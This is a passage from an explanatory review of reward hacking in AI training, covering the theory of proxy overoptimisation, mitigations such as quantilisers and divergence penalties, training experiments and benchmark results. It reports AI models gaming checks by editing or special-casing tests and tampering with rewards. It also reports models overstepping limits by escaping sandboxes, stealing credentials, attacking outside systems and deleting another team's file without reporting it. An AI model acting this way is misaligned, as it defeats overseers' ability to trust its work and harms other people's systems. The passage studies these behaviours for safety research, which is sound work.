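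If the tails are light, independent errors should do no harm. Yet measured curves show true quality falling under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, a small departure from independence is enough. True value is normally distributed as before, and the scorer is perfect except on outputs of middling value, between −1 and 1, where it makes unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling outputs with large positive errors. However high the score, the average true value of the selected outputs never exceeds 1, although far better outputs exist.

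Limiting the score to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case, but this is a drawback when the quantity being scored varies enormously. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also does not rule out exploits, since an exploit can reach the top of the range as easily as the intended solution can.

### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

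If extreme optimisation is the danger, one remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an exact method in a 2016 workshop paper. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a full optimiser.

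Picking from the top tenth makes any given action at most ten times as likely as before. In general the increase is at most $1/q$. If $c(a) \geq 0$ is the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy misses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for the top 10 percent and at most 100 times for the top 1 percent. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are the harmful ones. Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become, no other strategy earns a higher proxy score. (Best-of-$n$ selection obeys a similar limit, since it makes an output at most $n$ times as likely.)

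Suppose ordinary plans have true values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the proxy measures these values correctly. One plan in 1,000 is an exploit that gets the highest proxy score but has a true value of −1,000.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 84 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −1,000 |

Moderate pressure is much better than none, but strong pressure is disastrous. In exchange for safety, a quantiliser at $q = 0.1$ gives up the last few points that a flawless optimiser would have gained, because the ordinary plans it picks average only about 95. If a task needs a plan far better than anything common in the base distribution, a quantiliser with a safe $q$ will rarely find it.

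The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If 20 percent of base actions were top-scoring exploits, a quantiliser at $q = 0.1$ would choose only exploits. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive steps at $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives bounds for sequential tasks with faulty rewards and finds that their strength depends heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

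Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers proxies that omit benefits as well as harms. Quantilising gives the best worst-case guarantee when the omitted part can make an action much worse but only somewhat better. If the possible loss is limited, either full optimisation or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither gains nor losses are limited, only imitation guarantees anything.

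Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers achieved higher true reward than the optimiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at $q = 0.01$. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilisers were networks trained on a limited set of human demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorem, as any practical version would have to.

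### Stopping early

Developers can also limit pressure by ending training before further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a fall occurs. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell as pressure on the proxy increased. The rest did not show this pattern, even though most of their proxies were also wrong. The figure depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards and includes drops of any size, so it is not an estimate for real training. But it does show that a search can optimise many imperfect proxies almost completely without a late fall in true reward.

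Their explanation is geometric. If each possible policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest, as in the theorem on open sets. If the proxy's direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction from the interior raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it. The proxy still rises, but the policy now moves at an angle to the proxy's direction, which can lower the true reward. Each further face changes the policy's direction again, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

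This picture gives a rule for when to stop training if the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. When the policy moves at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as $\phi + \theta$, and once that exceeds 90 degrees the true reward might be falling. So training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below $\sin\theta$ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy. That fraction is half for $\theta = 30°$ and about 17 percent for $\theta = 10°$.

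In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time. It also lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, while most would still be improving. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can end with less true reward than careless optimisation would have. A designer who underestimates $\theta$ can also lose the protection altogether, so the rule needs a trustworthy estimate of how wrong the proxy is, which designers often lack.

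### Staying close to behaviour the designers understand

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing the result of optimisation with a base policy, and they use this definition to derive a method of preventing it. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be stronger when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward.

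Their penalty differs from the usual one in RLHF in two ways. It compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares only their choices within a situation. This matters because one small difference in steering can put a car somewhere the base policy never goes. It also replaces the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)},$$

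which punishes a policy much more for making very rare events common. In the heavy-tailed example above, the shift that raised the average score by 15 had a KL divergence of 0.0024. Its chi-squared divergence is about ten million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF. Optimising the proxy alone left the true reward below the base policy's in all four, while adding their penalty allowed the policy to improve on the base. But the penalty applies to every departure from the base policy, including harmless ones.

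Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the reliance on one particular proxy being nearly right. They train the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy (their term for the base policy). If optimisation raises the proxy by $g$, the true reward rises by at least

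$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

where both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ is the policy's divergence from it. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, the true reward is sure to rise by at least 0.2. If the same gain needs a divergence of 5, the limit is −0.4 and the guarantee is gone. If the correlation is only 0.4, the limit is about −0.5 even at a divergence of 2.

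These figures also show a drawback of this caution: a method that maximises this limit would keep the reference policy rather than accept the change with a divergence of 5, even if the true reward would have risen. In simulations, Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method in every environment, and higher average reward over a wide range of correlations. But the formula applies only to policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes visits. In other situations, which may be the ones that matter most for an agent with new tools, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, so it could be arbitrarily bad.

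Staying close to a reference policy also helps little if that policy is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the reference policy for comparison instead. The method trains an agent on the proxy, then asks an evaluator whether the agent's behaviour is better than that of a safe but mediocre reference policy. It uses the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and then trains the agent again. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch and performed at least as well as the alternatives. The agent need not stay near the reference policy, so it does not lose performance in the way that staying close to a bad policy would. However, the method requires repeated training and evaluators who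 can recognise the exploit. The experiments simulated the evaluators' judgements using the true reward, so they did not test whether people can do this.

### What remains of the strong claim

Optimisation always finds the exploit if the exploit has a positive probability and the highest score, nothing filters it out, and the number of attempts is unlimited. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed, what the starting policy already does, and how strongly training pulls the model back towards that policy. Developers can influence all three. For instance, if a starting model produces the exploit 100 times less often, developers can sample from it about 100 times as much before the risk is the same. Hard optimisation therefore doesn't always find the exploit, but a developer who cannot estimate the scorer's errors has no guarantee that their case is safe.

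Another gap in the theory is that most of these results treat the scorer's errors as fixed in advance and examine how strongly the search exploits them. This leaves out most of the cases that Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how true quality changes under optimisation pressure, left them out because the models of the time were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy actively. It warns that its curves may break down once models can. An agent that can alter its own score can create an error of almost any size, however well the scorer performed in testing.

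## Training experiments: what makes a model learn to exploit

Theory has to assume how large a scorer's errors are and what a search can reach. Training experiments can put both to the test.

### Pressure and model size

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurement of optimisation pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised a language model against each of these proxies. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

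$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, for instance, best-of-$n$ selection reaches its highest true score, 1.0, after about 1,400 draws, then declines slowly to 0.93 after 60,000. With larger proxy reward models, the true score peaked later and higher.

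Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found a more abrupt change in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which tested nine flawed proxies and found that five led to reward hacking. In some settings, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain level of capability. They varied capability by, for example, using larger networks or training for longer. In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and block the cars behind them, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast.

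Both patterns appear in a recent experiment with language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set, and the test software had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The model was given only the problem statements. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent. Its pass rate on a complete set of tests, not used in training, peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of its programs passed the incomplete tests but failed nearly all of the complete ones. The fall was much steeper than in Gao's curves, probably because the model had found a trick that worked on nearly every problem.

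After the same training, larger models hacked the reward much more often. The rate was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, though three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different families had rates between 45 and 50 percent, so the effect isn't specific to one family. Within the same training budget, the smallest model's search mostly couldn't reach the exploit.

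But size alone doesn't predict what a model will learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Models from Qwen, the family that Beigi and colleagues mainly used, learned to reward hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, once fine-tuned on some exploits, became much more likely to use others they had not practised, whether or not anyone asked them to. The two projects used different exploits and training, and one of these differences presumably explains why Qwen models reward hacked so much more in Beigi and colleagues' experiments.

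### What else the model learns

Passing a programming test by a trick does little harm in itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards such tricks. Working at Anthropic, the AI laboratory that develops the Claude models, they first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training where this kind of cheating was possible.

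The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests where it could not cheat on code. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work, although the training had rewarded none of this. Researchers call broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies. Developers could prevent the reward hacking, add more varied safety training, or tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the last method, known as *inoculation prompting*, the model still exploited its environments more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

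That result is the best evidence that the training set-up matters, because the reward and the exploits stayed the same and the instruction changed only whether taking the exploit broke a rule. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules becomes more willing to break them elsewhere, while a model with permission doesn't learn to break rules. Yet the 99 percent figure supports the view that hard optimisation always finds the exploit. When a model knows an easy exploit and training rewards its use, the model ends up using it almost every time, which is the closest any of the experiments come to a general law. How far the damage spreads beyond the exploit is much easier to change.

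The experiment can't show how often a model would discover the exploits unaided, since the documents had described them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The model showed no egregious misalignment, but it rarely succeeded at reward hacking, so the result is weak evidence about models that do succeed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI studied the same question with public code and non-production environments, and found only some emergent misalignment.

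The documents a model is trained on may also affect whether it exploits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations. In these preliminary experiments, such texts could make reward hacking more or less common. So two models put in the same environment under the same pressure can behave differently because of the documents they were trained on.

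### Eighty exploitable environments

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, tried to imitate a full training run at a laboratory that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. They collected 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were exploitable and used them for large-scale reinforcement learning on a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models.

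The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, went far beyond cheating on code. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked both internal and outside systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it was told that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was in scope. It described an outside company's systems as real and attacked them anyway. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons, then carried out an attack itself. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it.

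In these cases, its reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Where there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would score well, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. They also found the problem very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

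A simulation of the attack on Hugging Face allows a comparison with ordinary models. Anthropic published it in September 2026, in an assessment of incidents involving its own models. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to find a secret string, and it had no honest solution. The testers told the agent that this was a cybersecurity evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated software vulnerability would not count. The only way to get the string was to break into an internal service, use it to reach the internet, and then take private data from a simulated Hugging Face. The testers made each break-in technically easy, to measure willingness rather than skill. The agent could also find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack.

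Hacker-Opus attacked in 38 percent of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 26 to 52 percent. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked. Before it learned to reward hack, the model that became Hacker-Opus never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations by Qi and colleagues.

Every model in the comparison faced the same impossible task and the same tempting way around it, so training must account for most of the difference. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that a model will always use an exploit if it is easy enough. Comparing the trained model only with its starting version could not show whether exploitable environments or simply more reinforcement learning had caused the change. The ordinary models help separate these explanations because they had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, but on different data.

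The ordinary models that scored zero could still have true rates as high as 6 percent if each had about 50 runs, the number that would give a range of 26 to 52 percent. The same models did take harmful actions in some of Anthropic's other simulations. Hacker-Opus was trained on a high concentration of faulty environments, so the result doesn't show what effect a small number would have in an otherwise sound training run.

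### What training logs show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reviewed records of real training runs that mixed faulty environments with sound ones. Their findings seem to conflict.

For its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used another model to review the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, but some went further. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the environment where the original was stored and submitted an exact copy, which earned full reward.

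In a second case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, through an interface that had no way to set it. After exploring its environment widely, the agent found that its browser had administrator privileges and used them to change the time directly, which also earned reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the runs that produced the model that did most of the attacking. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing forbidden data, rose sharply.

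The arithmetic of a common training algorithm helps to explain why a few faulty tasks can matter. Beigi and colleagues used *group relative policy optimisation*, in which the model makes several attempts at each task. Each attempt counts in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If the reward is simply pass or fail and a share $p$ of attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of

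$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

A pass has a weight of 1 on a task that half the attempts solve, and 3.9 on an impossible task where one attempt in 16 passes by an exploit. A rare exploit on an impossible task therefore affects training more than an ordinary pass on a solvable one. OpenAI has not said whether it uses this algorithm, but any method that compares attempts at the same task tends to have a similar effect.

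Anthropic looked instead for *biased reasoning*, in which a model recognises a constraint, argues its way to a convenient conclusion and then acts against the constraint. The most common form, found in 42 percent of flagged episodes, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. The table gives the share of training episodes in which an automatic classifier found biased reasoning. Mythos 5 is the model behind the incident that most worried Anthropic, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer.

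| Model | Early in training | Late in training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% | −0.3 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |

Anthropic concludes that its environments do not obviously reward this kind of reasoning. It also examined a set of computer tasks in which flaws had made some intended solutions unavailable. Models sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts, on the grounds that the websites were only simulated. Mythos 5 did this in 0.65 percent of episodes early in training and 0.14 percent late in training. So even training on impossible tasks does not always make misbehaviour more common. The effect may depend on whether the misbehaviour earns reward, as it did in OpenAI's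 two cases.

The two sets of logs are compatible. OpenAI counted what agents did, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model reasoned its way around a constraint, and exploitation can increase while self-justification declines. This happened in the programming experiment. When Beigi and colleagues showed their model a fixed set of programs that cheated, it defended them as correct 82 percent of the time at step 40 but only 14 percent at step 200. By then it usually admitted that they failed the task, and its own cheating was near its peak. OpenAI also selected runs that had led to an attack, so they are unlikely to be typical.

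### Rewarding the model for stopping

Anthropic's records include something close to a controlled experiment. Midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the company continued training the same version of the model in two ways, one with more *alignment environments*. Some of these are ordinary tasks that developers have altered so that a legitimate obstacle makes them impossible. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get round the obstacle.

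Anthropic then scored both versions from 1 (best) to 10 in simulations designed to provoke biased reasoning. Their shared starting point averaged 5.2, the version with more alignment environments averaged 2.8, and the final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Both versions improved, so ordinary training had not made the problem worse, but the version with more alignment environments improved about twice as much. Part of that difference may be due to the final Mythos 5's new penalties for asking unnecessary questions.

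This is a practical way to reward an honest stop, with the same risk that the model gives up on tasks it could solve. Anthropic left its early alignment environments out of the released Mythos 5 partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and its employees preferred the version without them. The company now thinks the environments were not particularly to blame for the laziness and calls leaving them out a mistake. The developers' choice about the mix of tasks led two versions of one model, which shared most of their training, to differ in how readily they explained away a rule.

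A comparison by an independent researcher supports the same conclusion, though it isolates the cause less well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly by imitating good examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. On tasks with an honest solution and some natural shortcuts, V3 used an exploit 0.6 percent of the time (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and R1-Zero 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent).

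The intervals are consistent with roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero in 275 scored evaluations each, which is enough to establish a gap but not its exact size. Thaman also reports higher rates for R1-Zero in each of four kinds of task, but the figures for V3, between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, are too low to be simple counts from samples this small. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also lacked V3's imitation training, which may have taught V3 to do tasks as instructed. The comparison shows that what developers do after the initial training matters a great deal, but not which part of it matters.

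### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is wrong to assume by default that a trained system wants reward, though this is a natural way to describe Hacker-Opus. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to fetch pizza would be a reward optimiser if it gave up the pizza for the reward signal.

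Turner argues that in common training algorithms, reward is a number the algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. The model need never perceive that number. If shortcuts earn reward, training produces a model that takes shortcuts, but the model need not care about the reward itself. People similarly come to value their friends without aiming at the reward signals in their brains. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns methods that adjust a model's choices directly from the rewards it receives, without having it predict outcomes and plan.

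Much reward hacking is consistent with habit. A model that has learned to disable difficult tests may do so without taking a grader into account. The distinction matters for prediction, because a habit should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, while a model that aims to satisfy its grader will look for whatever the current grader rewards.

One step in the original argument does not apply to language models. Turner reasoned that training cannot reinforce a desire for reward, because a system can't know about reward early in training, when its goals are forming. But a language model trains on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and Turner has since withdrawn this step.

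Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, have tried to measure *reward-seeking* directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Models may distrust claims in their instructions, so instead of telling a model what the grader rewarded, the researchers trained two copies of it on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other copy learned the reverse.

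Their measure, the *grader gap*, is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. If the first copy used it in 80 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority rules out the simpler explanation that the articles had merely made one style more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions, but it stayed small when the articles set two other authorities against each other. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Here too, what the model believed the grader rewarded had far more effect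 on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

To check the method, they applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The gap was 86 points for one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second, weaker reward hacker showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression of it.

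These results seriously challenge the idea that reward only shapes habits, because the model's beliefs about the grader influenced its behaviour, and more so as training went on. But the results do not show that reward had become the model's final goal. The measure deliberately includes models that please the grader as a means to something else, and in the coding tests the model gave up nothing by choosing one style over another. The honesty tests come closer to Turner's pizza test, which requires a sacrifice, but in them the grader rewarded the model for finishing the task.

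Direct tampering with the reward would be clearer evidence. In Anthropic's earlier study of whether simple cheating develops into reward tampering, the model altered its own reward in far fewer than 1 percent of trials, as one would expect from Turner's argument. Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its reward, but its developers had chosen all of its environments because they were exploitable. Its behaviour therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce something close to a reward optimiser, but not whether it usually does.

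### Whether developers can remove the exploits

If exploitable environments are the main cause, developers could fix or remove them. Both companies do this, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It says some remain partly because its training runs are so large that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors leave some tasks without a working solution. It also says that it is sometimes unclear what needs fixing, because a hidden shortcut can be exactly what a user would want from an intelligent agent.

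Even a very low rate of bad behaviour can leave many bad examples in training. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that they were harmless in a simulation. In a run of ten million episodes, that would be 2,500 cases, and a reviewer reading episodes at random would have to read about 4,000 on average to find one.

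Fixing some of the weaknesses in a set of tests may reduce reward hacking less than the number of fixes suggests. When the reward-hacking rate in their programming experiment reached 40 percent, Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses in the tests and continued training. The model switched to the remaining weakness, and 60 steps later it was exploiting it in 49 to 61 percent of its programs, depending on which weakness they had left open.

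Clean training does not erase what the model has learned either. In another branch of the experiment, the complete tests replaced the faulty reward. Reward hacking fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent, but when questioned about programs that cheated, the model could still explain the trick about as well as before. When the faulty reward returned after 80 steps, reward hacking rose back above 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. If large models behave in the same way, one faulty environment late in training could revive a habit that months of repairs had suppressed.

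Eliminating reward hacking completely therefore looks unrealistic. Qi and colleagues think it will only get harder as models improve. They recommend attacking environments in advance to find their flaws, monitoring training transcripts, and using inoculation prompting to limit the effects of any reward hacking that still occurs. OpenAI now plans to set severity thresholds for intervening during a training run.

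Such thresholds would work better with advance warning. In the programming experiment, asking the model about programs that cheated gave about 40 steps of warning. Its ability to recognise and explain the trick passed a chosen level near step 124, before its own reward hacking became frequent. Its chain of thought was less informative, because about a third of what it could explain when asked never appeared there.

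## Tests of finished models: how often they take the exploit

If strong optimisation by itself led to exploits, the most capable models should use them most. Comparing finished models is a rough test of this, because developers train them differently. A capable model can also do more tasks as intended, so it needs exploits less often and may look better behaved than a weak model that is no more likely to cheat when stuck. Impossible tasks avoid this second problem, because no model can complete them without cheating.

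### A benchmark where every pass is an exploit

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two existing sets of programming problems so that they are impossible to solve correctly. LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained exercises, and SWE-bench consists of repairs to large real projects. Each problem has a written specification and a set of tests, and the researchers used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification. In a *one-off* task, one expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for a certain input must return 3 to pass. In a *conflicting* task, the tests require both answers for the same input. The model is instructed to put the specification first, and to stop and point out any faulty test. A program that passes has therefore broken the specification, and nobody needs to judge what the model intended.

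GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. The more capable of the eight models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7.

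The benchmark has two flaws. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what models learn when training rewards misbehaviour, discarded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. A model can hardly pass such a task without changing the file, so including these tasks probably lowers the measured rates. The benchmark also counts only exploits that work, so a model that tries one and fails gets the same score as a model that never tried.

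### Whether more capable models exploit more

Ghosh (2026) reports the latest ImpossibleBench scores in *Truthgate*. Ghosh ran the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026 on three Claude models of the same generation, of which Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest.

| Model | Passed one-off tasks | Passed all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
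| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |

The middle model cheated far more than the other two. Every exploit was a special case written for the faulty test. Such a special case can satisfy a one-off task but not a conflicting one, so the one-off rate is a better measure of the models' tendency to cheat.

AISI's July 2026 review of its cybersecurity tests counts failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. None of the five models was told to cheat, but all of them tried to in some runs. AISI's automatic monitor found attempts in 14.1 percent of runs by GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent by GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent by GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent by Claude Mythos Preview. The three OpenAI models are successive releases, and with 475 runs each, the differences between their rates are small enough to be chance.

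The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and counted it as cheating when an agent tampered with the scorer, crossed a boundary, or reached a goal in a way that undermined it. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

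| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and their cheating rates are near the bottom of the range. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, so a model with a low average could still cheat whenever it meets a particular situation. The chance of at least one cheat also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently carried a 0.8 percent risk, that chance would be 55 percent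 over 100 runs.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that capability alone leads to exploitation. They are weaker evidence about optimisation pressure, because the developers with the most capable models may also work hardest to fix their training environments.

Where models with higher benchmark scores do cheat more often, the cheating may itself have inflated the scores, since a model that cheats undetected can look more capable than it is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in that model than in any other publicly tested one. METR's estimate for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating. Such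 inflation may account for part of the trend that Zhong and colleagues saw in 2025, since they measured capability by scores on the original programming problems.

### Anthropic's simulations

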